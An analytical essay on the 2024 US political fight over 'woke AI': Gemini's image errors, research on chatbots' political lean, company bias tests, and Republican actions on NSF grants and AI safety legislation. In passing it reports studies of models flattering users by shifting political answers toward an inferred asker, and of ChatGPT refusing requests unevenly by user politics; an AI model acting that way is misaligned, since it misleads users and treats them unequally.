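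On this account, the language model that talks to the user writes a description and passes it to a separate image model, which in Gemini's case was Google's Imagen 2. The developer can give the language model standing instructions that the user never sees, such as to vary the race and sex of any people in the picture. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, told the Washington Post that a request for "portrait of a chef" could become "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". The next picture might get a different term.

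The image model then draws whatever the description contains, without checking it against history. If the instruction makes no exception for historical scenes, the language model treats "a Founding Father" the same way as "a chef", and the user gets an Indigenous Founding Father.

Mitchell also suggested that Google might have generated ten pictures for each request, ranked them by skin tone and shown the top four. That probably explains the pictures of the founding fathers less well, because ranking can only choose among pictures the model has already generated.

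Developers had a reason to adjust how image generators depicted people. Brookings cited a Bloomberg analysis of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, which found that it drew chief executives as white men and rarely drew women as doctors, lawyers or judges. The Washington Post found that a later version drew only non-white people when asked for a person receiving social services, although 63% of food stamp recipients were white. In July 2022, OpenAI had introduced a correction to its own image generator, DALL-E, for prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". The words "Founding Father" do not specify a race either, so a rule like this needs an exception for subjects that imply one. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable with a lot of work, but he thought Google's staff had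 probably not had the resources to do it in the time available.

Google does not seem to have intended Gemini to produce images of a female pope, but it did choose to vary the people in its pictures, and critics could reasonably object to that choice as well as to its execution. Semafor's reporter concluded that the controversy "isn't really about bias", because Google had made technical errors in the guardrails around a sound model, but that is only partly convincing. Of the four kinds of work that people call AI safety, the episode involved bias mitigation and refusals of offensive requests, but not testing for catastrophic risk.

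### Republicans take up the images

Elon Musk and the psychologist Jordan Peterson spread the pictures on X and accused Google of building a pro-diversity bias into its product. The *New York Post* put one on its front page. Platformer reported that House Republicans shared that page with the caption "Joe Biden's America". It expected chatbots' restrictive content rules to provoke a backlash from Republicans in Congress.

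The caption implied that the administration was responsible. Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, pursued that idea on 2 March. He wrote to Google's parent company, Alphabet, to demand its communications with the federal government, and said on X that House Republicans wanted to know "what role US government had in developing woke Gemini AI" (Mediaite's *Jim Jordan Vows To Get To The Bottom Of ‘Woke’ Google AI* (2024)). His question assumed that the government had played a role, which Google's explanation gave no reason to believe. But it was a natural question for Jordan, whose committee was already investigating pressure on social media companies.

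Three Republican senators, Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, Mike Lee of Utah and JD Vance of Ohio, wrote to Pichai on 3 June. Lummis's office said in its press release, *Lummis, Lee and Vance Demand Answers from Google Over Woke Gemini AI* (2024), that Gemini "intentionally" disregarded historical facts to "align with woke ideology". The senators were more careful in the letter itself, which her office also published. They wrote that Gemini's answers "appear to misrepresent objective facts" and did not use the word "woke".

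The senators complained about Gemini's text answers as well as its images. Gemini had refused to say whether Musk's memes or Hitler's atrocities had done more harm, and had not acknowledged that Hamas was a designated terrorist organisation. They asked whether Google had known about these problems before release and whether it would put factual accuracy ahead of "ideological viewpoints" in training. They also asked what a simple disclosure of a model's capabilities and limitations would look like. Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed this kind of disclosure in 2023, so a senator could worry about "woke AI" and still want more transparency from developers. The letter did not mention licences, the AI Safety Institute or catastrophic risk.

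### How a chatbot acquires a political lean

Google could correct a hidden instruction about images fairly quickly, but political bias in a chatbot's text is harder to trace because it can enter at several stages.

The first is the text that a model initially learns from. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reported more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every dataset it examined. It also compared the positions in the text with those that models expressed on the same policy issues, and found an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. This does not prove that the text caused the lean, but one of the models, OLMo 3, leaned the same way before its developer trained it further. Different ways of filtering web text made little difference to its overall political balance.

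Developers then adjust the model in a stage called post-training, partly by using the human ratings that Musk had criticised. They often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) tested open-source reward models on pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning political statements. All the models favoured the left-leaning statements, and the larger ones did so more strongly.

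The researchers then trained reward models to prefer true statements, using data with explicitly political content removed. In 11 of 12 cases, these models still gave left-leaning statements higher scores. The left-leaning statements may have been more accurate on average, or the models may have kept a lean from their original training text. The result is awkward for Musk's promise of a "truth-seeking" chatbot, because training a model to prefer truth did not make it politically neutral.

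Other researchers have compared models before and after post-training. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that the post-trained versions were significantly further left in all three families of open models it examined. David Rozado, a researcher who has run many such tests, also found a stronger left lean in chat models. But in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), he cautioned that models without post-training often write incoherent answers or ignore the question, which can hide a lean they already have. He added that if post-training does add bias, it may be unintended, because raters may follow the norms around them or guess what their employer wants.

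Deliberate training can also shift a model's politics. Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, moved a Llama model to the right with one set of preferred answers and to the left with another. By contrast, *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that further training changed models' scores, but the political content of the training data made no consistent difference. The results may differ because Agiza and colleagues chose their data to change the model's politics.

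Post-training can also introduce national preferences. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) examined seven families of open models and found that post-training at six of the seven developers moved answers towards the developer's own country or region. The models were often much more neutral before post-training. The study measured attitudes to countries, so it reveals little about left-right bias, but it is evidence that post-training can create a bias as well as expose one.

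Developers also write rules for how a chatbot should behave. OpenAI calls its rulebook the Model Spec, and Anthropic trains its chatbot, Claude, to have character traits meant to keep it even-handed. A system prompt gives the model instructions that apply throughout a conversation, and developers can use it to push a chatbot in any direction. Platformer noted that Gab, a right-wing social network, had released chatbots explicitly instructed to deny the Holocaust and promote the claim that climate change is a scam.

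Choosing web text for training is mostly not safety work, although developers may filter out dangerous or abusive material. Ratings, written rules and system prompts serve several purposes. A rater may prefer an answer because it is clear, is accurate, avoids a stereotype or declines to explain how to make a weapon. The last two reasons fall under AI safety in its broad sense, and only the last concerns catastrophic risk. Testing a finished model for dangerous abilities, the main job of the AI Safety Institute, does not in itself change the model's answers.

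### What the measurements found

The early studies used questionnaires. The best known is the Political Compass Test, in which the respondent agrees or disagrees with a list of statements and is placed on two scales, one economic (left to right) and one social (libertarian to authoritarian). Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 political tests in 2023, and 14 of them indicated left-leaning views. In 2024 he tested 24 models and found 23 of them left of centre, according to the summary in *POW* (2025).

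In 2025 Andrew Hall of Stanford, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers (Harrison 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 of the questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived a slant in the models of seven.

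OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived lean, four times that of Google's. Google, the company behind the most notorious "woke" images, had the weakest, and respondents' ratings of its models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. xAI ranked second for left-leaning slant, although its founder, Musk, had set out to avoid "woke" AI.

The study measured perceptions, and Hall accepted that a reader can see bias in an accurate answer. But the questions mostly involved conflicts of values, such as whether to keep the death penalty. One model argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and respondents saw its answer as left-leaning. When the researchers instructed models to take a neutral stance, respondents found the answers less biased and trusted them more.

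OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) set out a test with about 500 open-ended prompts on 100 topics. Each topic had five versions, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. One of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5 thinking, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- echoing and amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
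- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing political questions without good reason

Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had bias scores of up to 0.138 and 0.107, where lower is better. OpenAI said its GPT-5 models had reduced bias by about 30%. The models did well on neutral prompts and worse on emotionally charged ones. Strongly charged liberal prompts reduced their objectivity more than strongly charged conservative prompts did.

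OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That total includes answers about nonpolitical subjects such as recipes and computer code, so the figure does not measure how often political questions get slanted answers. OpenAI wrote the criteria itself, and GPT-5 thinking was both the grader and one of the models tested.

Anthropic published its own test in November 2025. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts, according to AiNews' *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude’s Political Even-Handedness*, and compared how well each model dealt with opposing political positions. The results were:

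| Model | Developer | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 97% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 94% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 89% |
| Llama 4 | Meta | 66% |

Fortune (2025) reported 94% for Sonnet 4.5, while Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported 95% for both Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, so Anthropic had GPT-5 grade 250 of the prompts as a check. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite, neutral reply that did not do what the user had asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether a vague reply counts as fair treatment.

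A model can be even-handed and still have a political lean. It may write equally good essays for and against gun control but favour one side when a user asks what to think. This may partly explain why xAI did well in Anthropic's test and badly in Hall's, although the two studies also covered different models.

The companies also had commercial reasons to do well. Fortune noted that they faced the Trump administration's new procurement rules, which followed the 2025 federal order on "woke AI". The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* suggested that Anthropic was adjusting Claude to suit current political demands.

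### Do questionnaires predict ordinary answers?

The main dispute over method concerns questionnaires that force a model to take a position. A chatbot talking to an ordinary user can instead explain both sides, ask a question or decline. A model's position on the political compass also means little if its answers change whenever someone rewords the question, a doubt reflected in the title of *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024).

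A good deal of evidence supports that doubt. The factor analysis of the Political Compass Test found that prompt wording changed the score. *Only a Little to the Left* found that several models' positions depended on which questionnaire the researchers used. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) hypothesised that a small model can score near the centre because it barely responds to the content of the statements, rather than because it holds moderate views.

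A model's political answers may also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) collected 30,990 responses from six models. All six leaned left on all three of its tests, but their answers shifted substantially when the prompt identified the user as a conservative Republican. The paper's explanation is that models tend to agree with whoever the prompt suggests is asking, and that a political questionnaire suggests a particular kind of person even when it doesn't describe the user. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found similar shifts across ten models, ten topics and three countries when a prompt changed the terminology, included a politically loaded premise or stated the user's ideology.

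These results make it hard to assign a chatbot one fixed political position. However, people in Hall's study also saw the left lean in written answers to political questions, so it is not limited to multiple-choice tests. Questionnaires seem to get the usual direction of the lean right, but they are a poor guide to how strong it is in practice or which company's model has more of it. Newer tests use requests closer to everyday use. *IssueBench* (2025), for example, consists of realistic requests for help with writing.

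### Does a left lean make AI safety ideological?

The conservative argument holds only if chatbots have a political lean, developers' adjustments are an important cause of it, and safety work is the part of those adjustments responsible.

The evidence about developers' adjustments is mixed. Chat models are often further left than the versions they started from, but the training text already leans left. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compared the original and adjusted versions of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded that the adjustments were shallow and did not change its partisan structure. On that account, post-training mostly covers up a lean the model already has, though it may work differently in larger models.

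None of these comparisons isolates safety training. The adjusted version of a model has learned to follow instructions, write in a certain style, avoid errors and refuse some requests, all at once. To separate the effects, researchers would have to train several copies of one model, adding only refusals of weapons requests to one and only bias mitigation to another, and then compare the copies' answers to ordinary political questions. Without such an experiment, nobody can say how much of the lean, if any, comes from safety training.

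*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) comes closer, because it examined refusals. The researchers had ChatGPT respond to users with liberal and conservative personas on subjects such as abortion, guns, immigration and the police. For each of the six statements they reported, the number of refusals differed significantly between the two groups. That supports the critics' claim that a chatbot's guardrails can treat people differently based on their politics. But the researchers did not vary the training, so the result does not show which part of it was responsible.

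There is also a theoretical case that safety and left-wing politics are linked. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the usual goals for a chatbot, to be helpful, honest and harmless, correlate strongly with left-leaning or liberal principles. If so, developers who pursue these goals will tend to produce left-leaning models, whatever their intentions. But this depends heavily on what counts as harm. People on the left and right disagree about whether a stereotype or an offensive joke is harmful enough to suppress, while almost everyone agrees that a chatbot should not help someone make nerve gas. The argument therefore applies much more strongly to bias mitigation and limits on offensive speech than to work on catastrophic risk.

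Hall's respondents saw a stronger left lean in the models from Musk's xAI than in Google's. That is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the conservative argument, because if progressive safety staff were the main cause of the lean, one would expect Musk's models to show less of it.

Republicans had better grounds for worrying about who controls these adjustments. A short instruction to be neutral changed how Hall's respondents saw an answer, and an instruction to favour one party would be just as easy to write. A licensing agency with a broad enough definition of safety could press developers to write instructions favouring either party.

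## 2024: House and Senate Republicans make the censorship case

On 6 February 2024, about two weeks before Google paused Gemini's images of people, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published a report accusing the National Science Foundation (NSF) of paying for AI censorship. The NSF funds much of the scientific research at American universities. The AI in question was software for finding and countering misinformation online, not chatbots. By December the same committee had extended the accusation to the Biden administration's AI policy in general. In the Senate, Ted Cruz argued about economic growth at the start of the year, but by the end he was warning that European AI rules would bring European censorship.

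### Grants for tools against misinformation

The committee and its Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government, both led by Jim Jordan, had examined Track F, an NSF programme that funded research on trust in online communication. According to The Washington Times (2024), House investigators said NSF had awarded nearly $40 million, and they focused on $13 million that went to three universities and a software company.

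WiseDex, a University of Michigan project with a $750,000 grant, combined AI with the judgement of ordinary people to help platforms find more posts that broke their rules, so a platform using it might well have removed someone's post. The other two projects were much further from removing anything. A team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison was building a tool to help journalists see which false claims were spreading and test ways of correcting them, and researchers at MIT wanted to teach people to check what they read online.

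The committee called the projects "AI-powered censorship and propaganda tools" that governments and large technology companies could use to restrict some viewpoints and promote others, according to The College Fix's *NSF paid universities to develop AI censorship tools for social media*. The committee had fairly good evidence about the researchers' attitudes. The Michigan team had offered its software to companies as a way to outsource the "responsibility of censorship". The House Judiciary Committee's *Biden's AI plan to censor you revealed* (2024) describes emails in which researchers on the programme told each other that Americans could not tell fact from fiction online. The researchers singled out conservatives, among others, which gave conservative taxpayers reason to object.

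The evidence that the grants had silenced anybody was much weaker. They could have done so only if a team finished its software, a platform adopted it, and the platform used it against lawful speech. If the platform did all this freely, the First Amendment would not apply, because it restricts only the government. The committee relied on grants, sales pitches and emails, and did not show that an official had made a platform use any of the tools. The suspicion had some basis, since the White House was pressing Facebook about vaccine posts in the same year that Track F began, and a company under that pressure might have welcomed ready-made software from a university.

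The Dakotan (2024) reported that NSF denied censoring speech or working with platforms to do so. Congress had also required some research of this kind. In a law that Trump signed in December 2020, it directed NSF to support work on manipulated media and on how to establish whether information is authentic.

Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican on the subcommittee, quoted its finding of a "years-long, intentional effort by NSF to hide its role" (Hageman, in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*). Jordan subpoenaed NSF within hours of publishing the report and complained that the agency had not produced "the highest priority documents" (Washington Examiner, *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research*, 2024). The grants were not secret, though NSF may have tried to avoid awkward questions. In November 2022, the Foundation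 for Freedom Online, a group that opposed the programme, had added up $38.8 million of NSF spending on misinformation.

Three Democrats on the House Science Committee, Zoe Lofgren, Valerie Foushee and Haley Stevens, accused Jordan of a year-long campaign to intimidate scientists and pointed out that their committee had exclusive jurisdiction over NSF (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee* (2024)). The intimidation complaint was serious because a professor who receives a congressional demand for emails may choose another subject next time. The jurisdiction point did not settle whether NSF should have paid for WiseDex.

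At a hearing on the day of the report, Greg Lukianoff, the president of FIRE, moved the discussion from research grants to regulation. He warned that officials acting in the name of "safety" or "alignment" (making AI systems do what people intend) could let a few people decide which ideas and questions everyone else may explore. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, put Biden's executive order on AI into the record, according to the transcript from the House Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government. At least some House Republicans were already treating the grants and the order as one subject.

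### Cruz, Vance and the platform

Cruz was still mainly making an economic argument. In a *Wall Street Journal* article on 25 March, he and Phil Gramm, an economist and former Republican senator from Texas, compared Biden with Bill Clinton (Cruz and Gramm 2024). They repeated Cruz's argument about the lightly regulated internet of the 1990s and said that Biden was impeding AI with "aggressive regulation" that could make the country lose its lead.

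The comparison is roughly right about Clinton, whose administration asked the private sector to lead on electronic commerce. But Congress also passed internet laws in those years. A 1996 law restricted indecent material, though the Supreme Court largely struck it down a year later, and two 1998 laws covered children's online privacy and digital copyright. These laws were narrow, so the internet's history supports Cruz's preference for narrow bills better than it supports having no laws. "Aggressive" was also a strong word for Biden's order, which mainly required AI developers to report on their largest models.

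The Senate Commerce Committee discussed AI and privacy on 11 July. The committee's *Attempts to Regulate the Totality of the Internet Will Hurt US Prosperity* records that Cruz objected to a proposed national privacy law as heavy-handed regulation of the internet and again asked for specific remedies for specific problems. Axios (2024) reported that JD Vance told the committee he was sceptical of AI regulation because it would entrench the largest technology companies. It also reported that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, was responsible for removing civil rights language on AI from the House version of the privacy bill. Republicans were thus resisting rules on algorithmic discrimination before "woke AI" had much of a place in legislation.

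Four days later the Republican National Convention adopted the party's platform, and Trump chose Vance as his running mate. The platform promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology's development. It said Republicans instead "support AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing."

The platform did not identify the left-wing ideas. They were most likely in the order's passages on equity, since its reporting rules dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The platform also did not mention licences or catastrophic risk. But the party, which had no settled position on AI in 2023, had now named free speech as a basis for AI development and promised to repeal the whole order, though only part of it had much to do with equity.

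### A bill for the AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration had set up the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) without legislation, so a new administration could close it or change its work without asking Congress. The Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act would have authorized it in law. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, introduced the bill in April 2024 with Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. Marsha Blackburn was also an original Republican sponsor, and Roger Wicker and Mike Rounds, both Republicans, signed on later.

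The Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, as Cantwell introduced it, would have had the institute help companies and agencies develop voluntary ways to assess AI systems, but gave it no power to license, fine or block anything. The institute could run tests, including red-team tests, using public information and whatever companies chose to provide. It would also have written voluntary guidelines on labelling AI-generated content, helped find security flaws, shared testing methods with allied countries and consulted a consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups. The bill would have raised the number of technical experts NIST could hire under a special procedure from 15 to 30.

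The institute's measurement research would have covered safety, reliability, security, privacy and how well people can understand how a system works. NIST's own list of what makes AI trustworthy is much the same, but includes fairness, which the senators left out. The bill's list of functions did not mention bias, misinformation or equity. An opponent could still point out that the institute was to build on NIST's risk framework, which does cover bias, and was to help ensure that AI systems did not violate "privacy rights or other rights". These were real grounds for objection, but limited ones, because the institute could only give advice.

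Blackburn defended the bill on conservative grounds, saying it would require the government to identify regulations that held AI back and would help find fentanyl and secure the border (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill*).

The committee took up the bill on 31 July, after several delays. The day before, Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024) reported that Cruz had filed dozens of amendments. One, which had no co-sponsors, would have replaced the whole bill with a ten-year moratorium on the AI regulations in Biden's order and in the AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding White House principles from 2022.

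In his opening remarks, Cruz accused rich AI entrepreneurs of regulatory capture. He argued that they exaggerated the dangers of their own products, placed former employees in government to write the rules and then applauded the result. He said the dangers were "all theoretical" because nobody had seen such damage from AI. He described a new bureaucracy that would stop AI from "spreading disinformation, promoting bias, accelerating climate change", and even wiping out humanity (Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*).

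This was close to Marc Andreessen's argument of the previous autumn, with misinformation, bias and human extinction on one list. Many technology companies did support the institute, as Cruz implied, but it is hard to see how a large company could use voluntary tests to keep out a small competitor. His argument fits a licensing requirement much better. The lack of past damage also doesn't settle much about weapons, because testing a model before release is meant to find out whether it could help with an attack before anyone tries. Cruz did accept that cybersecurity weaknesses were a risk worth guarding against now.

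The outcomes, as Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024) and Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024) reported them, were:

| Cruz's amendment | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Rescind Biden's executive order | Rejected, 14–12 on party lines |
| Require Congress to approve international agreements on AI | Rejected, with Young the only Republican against |
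| Remove environmental impact assessments | Rejected |
| Limit a separate AI accountability bill to high-impact uses | Rejected |
| Keep "woke" principles out of federal AI policy | Adopted |
| Keep people linked to large technology companies out of AI policymaking | Adopted |

Cantwell complained that the executive order was not "in any of the legislation before us today". Cruz replied that he thought the bill would expand the order. He also said that officials could use foreign agreements to "backdoor" European rules into American policy without telling Congress. Cantwell answered that agreements such as the one with Britain were non-binding. She was right, but Cruz's request to see them was reasonable, and an administration confident that they were harmless could have handed them over.

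The amendment that Nextgov called "no woke AI" applied to federal agencies, not to companies' chatbots. MeriTalk reported that it would have required the White House science office to instruct agencies to keep two ideas out of their AI policies: that any race or sex is naturally better than another, and that the country is "fundamentally racist or sexist". The wording closely followed Trump's 2020 order against "divisive concepts" in diversity training, which Biden had revoked on his first day in office. This provision would have changed little, because agencies were not issuing such AI guidance.

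The amendment had a more practical part, which covered "disparate impact or equity assessments", Transformer reported. A disparate impact is an unequal result from a rule that looks neutral. For example, hiring software that marks down applicants with gaps in their work history may reject more women, because women more often leave work to look after children. The employer can only find this out by comparing the results for men and women, which is a disparate impact assessment. An agency barred from calling for such comparisons would have had great difficulty addressing bias in AI, whatever its opinion of critical race theory. Critics told IT Brew (2024) that Cruz wanted to undo protections in Biden's order, and Democrats hoped to change the wording later.

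The committee then approved the whole bill by voice vote, along with most of the other AI bills on its list, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024). The only roll call on an AI bill was 19–7 in favour of the CREATE AI Act, which would have given researchers shared computing resources. These votes don't suggest that Republicans were united against AI oversight. The accountability bill that Cruz had tried to narrow came from John Thune, a South Dakota Republican whose colleagues elected him Senate leader that November. It would have had NIST monitor for dangerous AI activity and given the Commerce Department power to enforce rules, according to Government Technology's *Ted Cruz's Campaign to Keep Government Out of AI*, so it went further than the AISI bill that Cruz was fighting.

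The committee also passed a bill that day that Cruz had written with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The Take It Down Act made it illegal to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and required platforms to remove them on request. Civil liberties groups worried that people would abuse the takedown rule to remove lawful material. Cruz evidently thought that a precise definition and a real victim justified the risk. The same reasoning could support a law confined to models that help people make biological weapons, and it is perhaps the best argument Cruz gave against his own wider position.

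The full Senate never voted on the AISI bill. DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024) had warned in the summer that little time remained before the election, and suggested that some of the committee's provisions might end up in the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. The defence bill did not include them. Cantwell formally reported the AISI bill on 18 December, the day the Senate passed the defence bill, and FastDemocracy's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) lists no action after the AISI bill was placed on the Senate calendar. It lapsed when that Congress ended in early January.

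Lack of time only partly explains why the AISI bill failed. The Senate could still pass unopposed bills quickly, and in December it passed Cruz's Take It Down Act by unanimous consent. But Cruz was a determined opponent of the AISI bill, and he was about to become chairman of the committee it came from because Republicans had just won the Senate. A separate House bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, also failed to become law. Like the Senate bill, it would have authorised a testing body at NIST, but its title did not include the word "safety". The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, published a comparison of the two bills in November 2024.

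### Science grants and a foreign conference

In October, Cruz's staff on the Senate Commerce Committee published their own report on NSF, covering grants awarded under Biden from January 2021 to April 2024. They claimed that 3,483 grants, more than a tenth of the total and worth over $2.05 billion, promoted diversity, equity and inclusion or "neo-Marxist perspectives".

The researchers had mostly not been studying AI or misinformation, so the report added little to the February case about censorship tools. It did widen the complaint from a few grants to a whole agency, and Cruz objected to the content of the research. *Defending Hidden Figures*, published by House Science Committee Democrats in April 2025, replied that the staff's method of searching for terms associated with diversity could not support the totals. The Democrats also had a strong legal point. Federal law requires NSF to weigh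 the "broader impacts" of research as well as its scientific merit, and those include bringing more women and members of under-represented groups into science. A physicist who described such plans in an application was giving information that Congress had told NSF to consider. In a letter the same month, the House Science Committee Democrats (2025) urged the agency to reject Cruz's demands and keep its merit review system.

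Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland in November, the week officials from several countries' AI safety institutes met in San Francisco. He asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign groups trying to influence American AI policy had broken the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government, organisation or person to register. He singled out the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group that was helping to run a conference on safety frameworks for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models.

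The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* quotes the letter at length. The letter documented that the centre's staff had lobbied in Washington and commented on federal proposals, that NIST had cited the centre's work several times in draft guidance, and that the centre had research collaborations with the British AI Safety Institute. Most of the centre's board were foreign citizens, and its American branch had only a "virtual office".

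These facts do not establish a violation. Registration depends on whether someone acts at the request or under the control of a foreign principal, or with its money, and a research collaboration is not control. Cruz also called the centre the principal but said it should register, although the duty falls on the principal's agent. The American branch might conceivably have been an agent of its British parent, but the law exempts genuine academic and scientific work. Deciding such a case would have required records of who paid for and directed the lobbying, which Cruz did not have.

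Cruz linked the conference to censorship even less directly. He wrote that the centre "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy" because it counted unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. But the conference was about severe risks from the most advanced models, and the NIST draft was about their misuse, mainly for weapons and cyberattacks. Cruz argued that American cooperation with Europe on these risks would bring over the European Union's "censorship capabilities", citing the EU's action against Musk's social network X over alleged misinformation.

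The EU was investigating X under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, partly over how the company dealt with manipulated information. The April 2024 agreement between Washington and London that Cruz objected to instead concerned methods for testing AI models. American and British officials could agree on how to measure a model's knowledge of pathogens without either gaining authority over posts on X.

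### "Censorship's Next Frontier"

On 18 December 2024, the Judiciary Committee and the weaponization subcommittee set out the full argument in a staff report, *Censorship's Next Frontier: The Federal Government's Attempt to Control Artificial Intelligence to Suppress Free Speech*. Hageman's office later summarised two of its findings, that the Biden administration was already "funding AI censorship tools" and "coercing developers to suppress content" (Office of Rep. Harriet Hageman's *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship*). The staff also objected to the administration's work with foreign regulators.

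The Republican case rested on the largely sound premise that controlling AI means controlling speech. When a platform deletes a post, the author usually notices and can complain, but when a developer trains a chatbot to avoid a subject, nobody sees what it might otherwise have written. Millions of people may get the same evasive answer and take it as neutral, which would appeal to an official who wanted to shape public debate.

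The House Judiciary Committee then argued from its past investigations. Its staff had spent two years collecting evidence that officials had pressed social media companies, and its May report on Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had also covered Amazon's treatment of books. The Supreme Court had not decided in *Murthy v. Missouri* whether such pressure was lawful. The evidence is a good reason to watch for similar pressure on AI companies, but it does not show that any occurred.

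As evidence, the staff relied heavily on the administration's own language about advancing equity and preventing "algorithmic discrimination". The closest thing to pressure was a set of promises that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, made to the White House in July 2023. They agreed to test their models before release and to prioritize research on societal risks, including harmful bias and discrimination. Because the companies knew that regulation was possible, their promises were not entirely voluntary, and Republicans could fairly call this leverage.

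But the companies' promises did not include suppressing any particular opinion, and developers had already been working on bias without being asked. OpenAI, for example, had adjusted its image generator a year before the White House meeting. Decisive evidence of censorship would be messages in which an official told a developer to change what a model says about a political subject and suggested consequences for refusing. In March 2025, three months after his committee published its conclusion, Jordan was still asking AI companies for their communications with the Biden administration.

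The committee's December argument about funding built on the February report about Track F, and it left the same gap between paying for a tool and making a platform use it. The committee also had to connect the Track F teams, which built software for judging what people post, with chatbots. This assumes that a government willing to fund the detection of misinformation would also want AI developers to filter their models' answers. That is possible, and some researchers might have liked the idea, but a grant to a university does not oblige OpenAI to do anything.

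NIST's documents dealt more directly with chatbots than the grants did. The agency's guidance on generative AI listed "information integrity" and harmful bias among the risks that developers should manage. Democrats usually replied that voluntary guidance cannot censor anyone, which was correct as far as it went, but they overlooked how such guidance can acquire legal weight. In May 2024 Colorado enacted a law on AI discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, under which a company could defend itself by showing that it had followed NIST's risk framework. That would have given companies in Colorado a strong reason to follow guidance that NIST described as optional. But the law gave no one authority over what a chatbot said about vaccines or elections.

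The committee had better grounds for asking American officials to resist European demands about speech than for accusing them of conspiring to import those demands. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks". The Act defines these to include harm to fundamental rights or to "society as a whole", which a regulator could interpret as including lawful but unpopular speech. Developers often sell one model worldwide, so a change they make to satisfy EU regulators may also reach American users. But American officials had no part in passing the law, and their agreement with Britain covered testing.

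The staff recommended that the government stay out of private companies' decisions about algorithms and data where these concern misinformation or bias. They also recommended that it stop funding research related to censorship, not work with foreign bodies on AI rules that lead to the censorship of lawful speech, and avoid needless regulation that gives officials leverage over AI companies.

A ban on telling developers what their models may say about politics would barely have hindered efforts to prevent AI catastrophes. Applied literally, though, the recommendation on bias could also stop an agency from asking why a bank's software refuses loans to Black applicants with good credit, which is a question about lending and existing law. The effect of the advice on research depends on who decides which studies are related to censorship. A study of how foreign governments spread forged videos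 might count, and so might the kind of work that Congress requested in 2020. The effect of the advice on regulation depends on what counts as "needless". A federal licence would certainly give officials leverage, but the staff's principle does not settle whether a licence limited to biological weapons and cyberattacks is needed, which Blumenthal and Hawley had left Congress to decide.

Hageman's later bill, the Preventing AI Censorship Act, cites the December report and offers a narrower remedy. Her office presented it as a way for Americans to fight back when federal employees censor them through AI. Such a remedy deals with officials' conduct and could exist alongside a licensing law. It would give developers and users recourse if an agency used its control over releases to ask for friendlier answers.

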